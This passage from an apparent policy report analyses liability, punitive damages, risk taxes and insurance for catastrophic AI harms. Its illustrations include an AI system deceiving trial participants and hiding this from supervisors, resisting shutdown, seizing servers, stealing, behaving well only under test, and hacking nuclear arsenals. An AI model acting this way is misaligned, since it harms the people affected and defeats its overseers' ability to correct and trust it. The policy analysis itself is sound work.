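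Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can restrict this defence in some circumstances. Where it remains available, victims of a new kind of AI failure may receive nothing from the developer, even if they prove its model was defective.

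## Can courts charge for disasters too large to compensate?

Courts cannot make a developer pay in full for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts, but they might be able to charge it for the risk beforehand. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes doing this when a smaller, related accident occurs. The developer would compensate the people it hurt and also pay punitive damages, an award on top of compensation, for the larger risk it had taken.

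In Weil's main example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. Some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries but not the risk of worse harm, and the company had no good reason to be sure that a system that deceives people would do nothing worse. Weil told AXRP that charging for this risk resembles the way criminal law punishes attempted murder more severely than assault.

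### How large would the award be?

The aim is for a developer to expect to pay as much as the harm it expects to cause. Let $N$ be the expected loss that victims could never collect, $a$ the chance of an accident small enough to compensate, and $D$ the punitive award after that accident. The developer's expected payment is $a\times D$. This equals $N$ if

$$D=\frac{N}{a}$$

Suppose a release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster after which nobody could collect anything. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the release also carries a one-in-ten chance of a compensable accident, the award for that accident should be $10 billion, so that the developer pays $1 billion on average.

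Such an award could change the decision of the $300 billion developer that turned down a $500 million safeguard because it saved only $300 million in expected damages. Victims could not collect the other $700 billion of the $1 trillion loss. The safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, which reduces the expected uncollectable loss from $1.4 billion to $700 million. If the punitive award follows an accident with a one-in-ten chance of happening, it must be ten times that expected loss, so the safeguard would reduce it from $14 billion to $7 billion. This would save the developer another $700 million in expectation, bringing its total saving to $1 billion, the same as society's. Because that is more than the safeguard costs, the developer would buy it.

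Weil does not always divide the expected loss by the chance of the accident that leads to the award. In an example from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), 100 trial participants lose $100,000 each because of an AI system that also had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total. That is the full expected loss from the catastrophe, so it is the right award only if the participants' losses were certain to happen. If the chance of those losses was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

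His fuller formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, does include the division:

$$S=N\times\frac{C_P}{C_T}\times\frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

Here $S$ is one person's punitive award, $C_P$ is that person's own loss, and $C_T$ is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected. With a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million accident, $C_T$ is $1 million. If $N$ is $1 billion and the last fraction is 1, someone who lost $100,000 receives $100 million, and 100 such people together receive $10 billion. But the same article suggests that juries could estimate $C_T$ from the harm the system actually did. That would be $10 million, so the total award would fall to $1 billion.

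The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. $E_P$ is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. $E_A$ is the average of this value across all compensable harms. If work on deception does more to prevent a catastrophe than work on arithmetic errors, a patient whom the system deceived would receive more than one who lost the same amount through an arithmetic error.

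Damages for the risk of human extinction could be more than a developer can pay. At the regulators' $10 million per life, eight billion deaths would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is worth $80 billion. For an accident that had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the award would be $800 billion, more than the developer's $300 billion. Taken to its logical conclusion, existing law could instead award nothing for a painless extinction, because damages for a death usually leave out what life was worth to the person who died, and no relatives would be left to claim for their own losses. Weil doubts that courts would go that far, but he wants legislators to fix the rule.

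### Would American law allow it?

A $10 billion punitive award for $10 million of actual damage would be 1,000 times the damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. It overturned a $145 million award against an insurance company that owed $1 million in ordinary damages. At nine to one, the developer's punitive award would be $90 million. A one-in-ten chance of paying that would cost the developer $9 million on average, less than 1 per cent of the risk it imposed.

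The guidance is not a fixed limit. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award that was 526 times the ordinary damages. *State Farm* also lets courts consider "potential harm", but only to the person suing. This helps Weil little, because nearly all of the $10 trillion loss would fall on other people. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case.

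According to *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a chapter critical of the ruling, the Court was partly concerned that defendants should have fair notice of how severe a penalty could be. Weil thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might meet this concern. A statute could also remove the usual requirement that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to drop that requirement on their own. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and would affect all of injury law, not only AI cases.

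Legislators would also have to decide who gets the money. If someone who lost $100,000 could receive $100 million, people might try to get injured. Weil suggests paying part of the award into an AI safety fund. If the state ran the fund, developers could argue that the payment was an excessive fine, which the Constitution also forbids.

### Would a fixed multiplier be simpler?

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal before Weil did. *Foom Liability* takes its name from a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly and escapes its owners' control. Hanson worries less than many people about this happening soon, and he wanted a rule that would help a lot if the danger is high and cost little if it is low. He reasons that such a disaster requires many things to go wrong together, so there should be many more near misses in which only some of them do. The owner of the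 AI system would be strictly liable for

$$D=(M+H)\times F^{k}$$

where $H$ is the victims' loss, and lawmakers choose $M$ and $F$. The exponent $k$ counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
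- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose lawmakers set $M$ at $10 million and $F$ at 5, and a court finds that four conditions contributed to the $10 million of harm in the clinical trial. The developer would owe $12.5 billion. With three conditions it would owe $2.5 billion, and with five it would owe $62.5 billion. The lawyers would therefore argue over whether the monitoring was negligent and whether the range of tasks was wide.

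Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit them much, since a system can be partly self-improving, and he sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. The formula also ignores how likely a catastrophe was. But its inputs are easier to argue about in court than the probability of human extinction, and a developer could estimate what it might owe. Weil told AXRP that a simpler approximation of his own formula would be very useful if somebody could devise a good one.

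### Could the government tax the risk instead?

A tax would not depend on an accident happening first. In the illustration, the developer would pay $1 billion before the release, whether or not any harm followed. That is the same expected cost as a one-in-ten chance of a $10 billion award, but a company worth $2 billion could afford only the tax. A tax would also cover disasters that come without warning.

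Trout proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run. In return, the state would cover their largest losses. He would set the fee by regularly surveying experts, including the developers, about the chance of various disasters. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted. If 30 per cent put a risk at 1 in 10,000 when the group had expected only 10 per cent to do so, they would earn a bonus. In theory, respondents who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too. A developer would still want to understate the danger to reduce its fee, so Trout suggests ignoring its own answer when setting that fee. He accepts that the method needs more testing, and even honest experts could be wrong.

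Weil likes carbon taxes because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whoever emits it. But two AI models of the same size can pose very different dangers. A tax on computing power would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one and give neither any reason to spend more on safety. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government cover, because those fees depended on a plant's maximum output. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. He also mentions individualised fees, which would reward safety if the experts could see each developer's precautions.

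### What if no smaller accident comes first?

Under Weil's method, the developer pays nothing if the catastrophe is the first accident. This could happen if an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist being shut down, or if a terrorist succeeded at the first attempt to make a pathogen with a model's help. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if developers can be confident that no smaller accident will happen, and that other policies would then be needed.

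Weil has two partial replies. First, a developer that fears a $10 billion award will be careful to avoid it, so liability can work without the accident happening. Second, he expects many dangerous systems to fail in smaller ways first. For example, one might scam people online for money and take over the server it runs on before anyone can shut it down. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer can't be sure in advance which it has built. Weil admits he doesn't know how often this would be true.

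As the smaller accident becomes less likely, the award has to grow, until the developer can't pay it. The table shows this for a $1 billion risk and a developer worth $300 billion.

| Chance of a compensable accident | Award needed | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $300 million |
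| 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $30 million |

The developer bears the whole risk only if the chance of a compensable accident is at least 1 in 300. For a start-up worth $5 billion, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 5. Weil's method therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem much more for rich companies than for poorer ones.

A court also cannot award damages unless an injured person brings the case. *foom liability*, a commentary on Hanson's idea, describes a hypothetical AI system that hacks its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, with no clear harm to anyone innocent. It suggests a penalty of around $10 billion. A court could not award that as damages, but a government could impose a fine.

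Victims may also settle for less than the full award. The 100 trial participants might accept $10 million each, a hundred times what they lost, to avoid years of appeals. The developer would then pay $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and if it had expected to settle for that amount, the threat of damages would have been only a tenth as strong.

### Would developers prevent only the small accidents?

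Weil told AXRP he worries that a developer could try to avoid punitive damages by making small accidents rarer without making a catastrophe any less likely. The developer might, for instance, stop its system from lying to patients but leave it just as likely to deceive its supervisors.

Weil's formula removes much of the temptation if juries apply it correctly. Cutting the chance of a small accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 raises the award from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $1 billion. But if juries awarded only the $1 billion expected loss, as in his simpler example, the same change would cut the expected payment from $100 million to $10 million. The developer would save $90 million without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Even with the right formula, it could save money by cutting the chance of a small accident below 1 in 300.

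Developers could also avoid finding out how dangerous their models are. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, because the results can become evidence against them. Under Weil's proposal, an internal memo that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 could support a $10 billion award. Weil would judge developers by what they should have known, but it is hard to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms or report them.

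He also warns that a company facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection", taking more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A $10 billion award after a fairly minor accident could put a smaller developer in that position.

### Can a jury estimate the chance of catastrophe?

Ordinary liability can work even when people disagree about the risk. But under Weil's proposal, the jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, the same estimate a government would need to set a tax.

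Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would be better placed to make one than a regulator. The jury would decide later, with evidence of how a particular system failed and experts from both sides. But it would have to estimate what a reasonable developer should have believed at the time, without being swayed too much by the failure.

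He suggests building the estimate from tests of the model. One set of tests would measure the chance that the system could cause a given kind of catastrophe, and another would measure the chance that it would do so if it could. If the first is 2 per cent and the second 0.5 per cent, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from all the scenarios tested gives a minimum for $N$, since the testers may not have thought of every scenario. The result would be too low if the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

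Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates and the results to vary widely, and he thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Weil doesn't mind variation as long as juries are right on average, but mistakes about very small probabilities may not average out. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 10,000, and juries are equally likely to say 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, each wrong by a factor of ten. The awards would be $100 billion and $1 billion, averaging $50.5 billion, about five times the correct $10 billion. A developer might then abandon a release that would have benefited society.

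Experts disagree by more than that, and developers that dismiss the danger will expect juries to dismiss it too. Weil accepts that these developers might take too little care. Still, his proposal gives them more reason to worry than ordinary liability does. Even a developer that rules out a catastrophe can't so easily ignore a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident, followed by a trial in which a jury decides how dangerous the model was.

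## Will private insurers cover catastrophic AI losses?

Private insurers will probably pay for only a small part of the damage in an AI catastrophe. In 2026, the limits on AI policies are tiny compared with a $100 billion loss, and many insurers want the right to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

### What makes a risk insurable?

In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out nine conditions that insurers still use to judge new risks. House fires meet them well because they happen often enough for insurers to know the odds, one fire rarely destroys a whole city, and an inspector can check the wiring. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applied the conditions to generative AI. Its publisher, the Geneva Association, is a group of insurance chief executives.

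| Condition | What an insurer wants | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and at a fairly predictable rate | Hard to judge when nobody systematically checks the outputs |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Serious problem: faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Serious problem: fines and reputational damage can be very costly |
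| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the odds | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information | The insurer can see how risky the customer is | Serious problem: insurers struggle to check the risks and how customers manage them |
| Premiums | The price covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small businesses |
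| Coverage limits | The policy pays enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts insurance for this activity | Harmful or biased content may make some policies unacceptable |
| Law | The law permits the cover and is clear enough to write a policy | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are open to debate. They single out the three failures marked in the table, while CSIS gives a different list of three, with loss frequency in place of the average loss.

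That assessment covered businesses' everyday use of AI. Catastrophes do worse on one of its conditions, the availability of data on past losses. Chatbots make enough mistakes for insurers to learn how often to expect a claim, but engineered pandemics are too rare for that. The lack of data could therefore be a lasting problem for the largest disasters, even if it is temporary for ordinary errors.

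The information problem is also worse for frontier developers. An insurer that examined OpenAI in January 2026 could hardly have known that the company would weaken its models' safeguards for a test in July. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the Geneva Association's work, notes that insurers can often judge a company's cyber defences from public data, but companies mostly keep their AI systems private.

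An insurer that can't tell safe customers from risky ones may lose the safe ones, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose 50 careful companies each have a 1 per cent annual chance of a $50 million claim, and 50 careless ones each have a 5 per cent chance. A careful company costs the insurer an average of $500,000 a year, and a careless one costs $2.5 million. To break even with a single premium, the insurer has to charge every company $1.5 million a year. If the careful companies refuse to pay three times their expected claims, only the careless ones stay, and the insurer loses an average of $1 million a year on each.

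A Geneva Association survey of 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance hints that the riskiest businesses are the keenest to buy cover for AI failures. Demand was strongest among businesses that had already suffered severe ones. But a bad experience can also make a company more careful, so the survey doesn't prove the link.

The maximum loss is easier to deal with, at least in principle, because insurers can limit what each policy pays, though a low limit leaves most of a catastrophic loss uninsured. An insurer with $5 billion cannot promise to pay for a $100 billion disaster, but it can sell a policy that pays up to $50 million. If 20 insurers each sold one developer such a policy, the developer would have $1 billion of cover, and victims of that disaster could collect 1 per cent of their losses from insurance.

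### When does pooling stop working?

A limit protects an insurer from one enormous claim, but not from thousands of claims at once. The table again uses the example of a thousand companies that each have a 1 per cent annual chance of a $50 million claim. The expected cost is the same in every column, and only the cause of the claims changes. The standard deviation measures how far the annual cost typically is from the average.

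| | Every company fails separately | A shared model causes a tenth of expected claims | A shared model causes all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Standard deviation | $157 million | $1.6 billion | $5 billion |
| Chance that all thousand claim in one year, costing $50 billion | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

An insurer with $1 billion available would run short less than once in 500 years if the companies failed separately, and about as rarely in the middle column. If separate failures did cause a shortfall, it would usually be one or two claims, or $50–100 million. If the shared model failed, the insurer would be $49 billion short and would pay each customer 2 cents for every dollar it owed. A regulator that looked only at the chance of bankruptcy would miss this difference in the size of the shortfall.

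More customers would not solve this. If $n$ customers' claims each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average claim is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}+\rho\,\sigma^2}$$

The first term shrinks as the insurer adds customers, but the second does not. When companies fail separately, $\rho$ is zero, and doubling the number of customers reduces the standard deviation per customer by 29 per cent. In the middle column $\rho$ is about 0.1, and doubling reduces that standard deviation by less than 1 per cent while raising the bill for a shared failure to $100 billion.

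Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. A reinsurer can balance Florida's hurricanes against Japan's earthquakes, because one does not make the other more likely. But if companies in both places rely on the same AI model, it can fail in both on the same day. CSIS therefore thinks such a failure would resemble terrorism or a pandemic more than an ordinary accident. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, policy amendments and sets of exclusions, and calls the dependence of many businesses on a few underlying models the clearest new obstacle to insurance.

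An insurer could protect itself by limiting how many of its customers use any one model. But it would need to know which models they use, and CSIS reports that insurers generally don't. A small business may not know which model its accounting software runs on, either.

Frontier developers themselves are hard to insure for a different reason, which is that there are too few of them to form a pool. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of causing a $20 billion claim, which is about the most Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but insurers need $20 billion available in case the claim comes. If their investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the annual premium rises by $1 billion. The real premium would be lower, because insurers can use the same money to back hurricane policies, since both disasters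 are unlikely to strike in one year. It could still be many times the expected loss, and a developer with plenty of cash might prefer to bear the risk itself.

### What would insurers pay today?

Much of today's cover for AI losses is unintended. According to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI-related risks comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The industry calls this "silent AI". For example, if an AI agent harmed patients by changing their prescriptions, a hospital's insurer might have to pay under a liability policy that doesn't mention AI, even though it had charged nothing for that risk.

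This helps victims while it lasts, but The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS, which cites that report, adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions this year.

These figures count requests and companies, not policies, so they don't show that most businesses have already lost cover. AIG, a large American insurer, sought permission to use exclusions but said in 2025 that it had "no plans to implement them at this time", as Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* reports. Still, an insurer with approval could add an exclusion when a policy is renewed, often within a year. Silent policies might pay victims of the first large AI disaster, but insurers could add exclusions before a second.

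A few insurers sell explicit AI cover. CFC added it to seven types of policy in June 2026. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market, covers legal costs and damages when a model makes errors or performs worse than it should. Munich Re sets its prices partly by a model's error rate. This works for a tool that screens mortgage applications, because the insurer can run it on 10,000 old applications and count the mistakes. No similar test would show how often a model will help someone start a pandemic.

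These specialist policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer. AIUC, which specialises in insuring AI, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay 0.3 per cent of that, even if every policy applied and there were no legal costs.

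Large companies sometimes set up a captive, an insurer that they own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI had discussed setting one up, but said in 2025 that it did not have one. Captives are also growing quickly among owners of AI data centres, but for physical risks, not claims from the public (Naik 2026, *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*).

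A captive insurer makes a company set money aside, which could help victims if the company later spent everything else. But it doesn't spread the risk unless it buys reinsurance. If a developer put $500 million into a captive without reinsurance and then faced a $2 billion claim, the developer would still owe $1.5 billion after the captive paid out.

Anthropic has told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). The warning is in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on 26 October, which American companies must submit before they first sell shares to the public. The filing also warns that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of "the insurance industry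 in the aggregate", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Insurers may also lack the expertise to cover such a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Companies list many risks in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so the warning in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of how much coverage insurers would sell. Anthropic's experience with a smaller loss is more informative. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It adds that Anthropic has given other parties indemnities with no cap.

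Anthropic would then have to pay most large claims with its own money. It has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. That would be enough for a $20 billion claim, and perhaps for a $100 billion one. But Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so after a disaster the victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the remaining money.

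### Are the fears exaggerated?

Many of these figures come from organisations with a financial interest in insurance. The Geneva Association, whose members are insurers and would benefit from higher demand, found that over 90 per cent of the businesses it surveyed wanted cover for generative AI, and that more than two thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Gallagher, an insurance broker, reports that one in five insurance professionals have customers with AI-related losses. Brokers earn more when customers worry about gaps in their policies. AIUC's $100 billion estimate helps advertise its product. Established insurers can use alarming forecasts to justify excluding AI risks, raising premiums or asking the government to cover the worst losses.

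The figures could still be right, but the cover insurers sell is better evidence than their survey answers. An insurer that refuses to offer more than $50 million of cover is turning down business, so it is unlikely to be doing so just to make a point.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Policies that don't mention AI already cover some of it, they point out. They expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which also began with tiny amounts and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. They want courts to consider different kinds of AI liability separately, since a problem with insuring copyright claims, for instance, need not prevent insurers from covering injuries.

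They are probably right about ordinary losses. If AI tools make thousands of small errors a year, insurers will learn which customers have the most and charge them more. Even the new exclusions have a precedent in cyber insurance, where insurers removed a risk from general policies and then sold separate cover for it. But that market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and did little to make customers more secure. AI cover could take less time, since Jia and colleagues report that generative AI can help insurers simulate rare events.

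The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Insurers are now getting permission to remove silent cover. The cyber market is also too small. Even if insurers could spend the whole $16.6 billion on one disaster, they would pay for only a sixth of a $100 billion loss. A catastrophe could also bring different kinds of claims at once. In the six-day power cut described earlier, families would claim for deaths, factories for lost sales and perhaps shareholders for bad management, and one insurer might have sold policies covering all three.

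Abraham and Sharkey could reply that insurers already cover hurricanes that cause tens of billions of dollars of damage. This is a good reason to expect AI limits to rise well above $50 million. But insurers have more than a century of hurricane records, and they know that a storm in Florida will not also flood Tokyo. With AI, they lack long records and can't assume that losses will be confined to one region. Even if limits eventually reached Trout's $20 billion, the developer, the victims or the state would have to bear the remaining $80 billion of a $100 billion disaster, or $980 billion of a $1 trillion disaster.

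## Should developers be required to carry insurance?

Governments should require developers to insure against losses that they could cause but could not pay for, provided that insurers will sell the coverage. If the law required far more coverage than insurers offer, no developer could operate legally. Requiring only the $50 million of coverage that insurers already sell would make little difference in a catastrophe. A workable requirement for frontier developers is probably a few billion dollars each, and they would probably have to set up a new insurer to provide it.

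Requiring insurance could serve two purposes, paying victims and making developers more careful. Paying victims is easier because it doesn't require the insurer to know anything about AI safety. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion causes $3 billion of harm. Without insurance, its victims would share at most $1 billion with its other creditors, such as the companies that sold it computing power. A $2 billion policy would cover two-thirds of the victims' losses, and none of that money would go to the other creditors.

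Whether victims are compensated also depends on the policy's terms. Insurers can refuse to pay when a customer has broken the policy's conditions. This encourages developers to comply, but if a developer ignored its safety conditions, its victims would get nothing from the insurer. Legislators could require the insurer to pay victims first and then try to recover the money from the developer. Some policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Under such a policy, if a developer released a model for anyone to download, let its insurance lapse and went bankrupt, no insurer would pay for an attack using that model three years later. The law would therefore have to require cover for claims made after a policy ends.

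### How could insurance make a developer more careful?

Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harm to other people. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests this as a model for AI, because insurers that pay for crashes have a strong reason to price the risk accurately. A driver with no savings might ignore a small chance of owing $1 million, but would still have to pay a higher premium.

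An insurer can charge a developer less for taking precautions, inspect its work, or refuse to cover it unless it adopts a particular safeguard. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. American car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags, according to Trout.

In the earlier example, a developer worth $300 billion turned down a $500 million safeguard that would have halved a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose the law required the developer to buy $200 billion of cover on top of its own wealth. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium would be $400 million without the safeguard and $200 million with it. The safeguard would also save the developer $300 million in expected damages, for a total saving of $500 million, just enough to pay for it. With $20 billion of cover, which is far more than insurers offer today, the developer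 would save only $320 million and would still turn the safeguard down.

Insurance does little to make a developer safer if the developer isn't liable. Weil and Arnold criticised California's working group on frontier AI for suggesting otherwise in its draft report. A liability policy pays only what the customer legally owes. If an AI model causes a power cut and the victims can't prove that the developer was negligent, the insurer owes them nothing, so it has no reason to charge more for a model that could cause one. Trout gives the example of factory accidents: after American states made employers liable for them in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways over those years, so the whole drop can't be attributed to insurers.

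Insurance can also make a developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In an earlier example, $2 million of testing cut the chance of a $100 million port closure from 5 to 2 per cent. A developer that would have to pay for the closure itself saves $3 million on average by testing. If an insurer would pay for everything and bases its premiums on revenue, testing saves the developer nothing. If the developer had to pay the first $20 million, testing would still save it only $600,000 on average. The developer would have to bear about $67 million of the loss for testing to be worth the cost.

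A law that made rich developers insure against losses they could easily pay might therefore cause more accidents. Trout finds a similar pattern in studies of pollution insurance, which sometimes increased small, frequent pollution but seems to have reduced disasters such as major oil spills. This is a good reason to require insurance only for large losses and leave developers to pay for smaller ones.

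### What happened in Texas and Michigan?

The best test of a mandate comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. Drillers can pollute groundwater, especially if they abandon a well without plugging it, and many of those in Texas were small enough to avoid paying for the damage by going bankrupt. In 2001 the state began to require a bond from every producer. A company with little cash usually buys a surety bond from an insurer, who pays the state if the company goes out of business and leaves damage behind. The insurer charges more if the company is financially weak or has a poor safety record.

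Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Renewal dates depended on when each company had first applied, so the rule reached companies in different months for reasons unrelated to safety. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these differences to separate the effect of the rule from other changes in the drilling industry. Under the rule, small companies produced less and did much less environmental damage. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Small companies also broke water-protection rules less often, while large companies' behaviour hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

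An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), found that about 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately, almost 70 per cent more than usual. Those that left were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut their oil production by about 4 per cent on average, while the largest 20 per cent did not cut production. Far fewer producers left wells unplugged, and there were fewer blowouts.

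The rule has done much less to pay for the damage. Bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). By April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells (abandoned wells with no known owner who can pay) (Oil & Gas Watch, 2026). That was 37 per cent more than a year earlier. One cause is that companies sell ageing wells to smaller and smaller buyers, some of which then fail. An AI developer could similarly sell an old model to a company with no money.

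Other states have shortfalls like Texas's. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared 13 states and found that in 11 of them, the required bonds were too small to cover the cost of plugging an average orphaned well. A small bond can make companies noticeably more careful and still leave taxpayers with most of the cost.

Underground fuel tanks show why the price of cover has to depend on the risk. In the late 1980s, new federal rules made petrol stations and other tank owners prove they could pay for leaks. They could buy $1 million of insurance or join a state fund. The funds typically charged $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was rusting steel or new fibreglass. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois rescued its fund by raising fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund, and tank owners there had to use private insurers, which charged more for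 risky tanks.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20 per cent relative to those states. Owners closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million. The study is strong evidence against a fund that charges careful and careless companies the same, but it compares two kinds of cover, so it does not show what would have happened with no cover.

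In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) also found that insurance reduced tank leaks. They argue that fines did too little because small owners could declare bankruptcy, and that safety rules did too little because regulators could not check every site. An official can easily check whether an owner has a policy, and the insurer then has a reason to check the tank. This advantage would be smaller for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a few developers to inspect.

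Tank insurers also had a much easier job than AI insurers would. American tanks still leaked about 12,000 times a year in the mid-2000s, so insurers had plenty of data. They knew that fibreglass tanks don't rust, whereas nobody knows an equally reliable way to make a frontier model safe.

### Would insurers be good regulators?

Some legal scholars think insurers can regulate companies better than officials can. In a short version of their argument, published by the Cato Institute, they write that government regulators usually know no more than anyone else and are not paid for performance, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

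Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent, because serious accidents are rare there too. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants it covers. Plants that do badly pay a surcharge. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports.

He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government report at the time had put it at once in 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the government's would mean one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers charge extra when they are unsure about a risk, so estimates based on premiums will tend to look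 accurate whenever officials have been too optimistic.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives insurers part of the credit for a fall of more than 90 per cent in safety incidents at American nuclear plants. How much they deserve is hard to determine, because the plants also have a strict federal regulator, and an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects them too. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the utility's board warnings that managers had ignored. Insurance gave the institute some of its power, because the plant owners' mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, requires members to join the institute.

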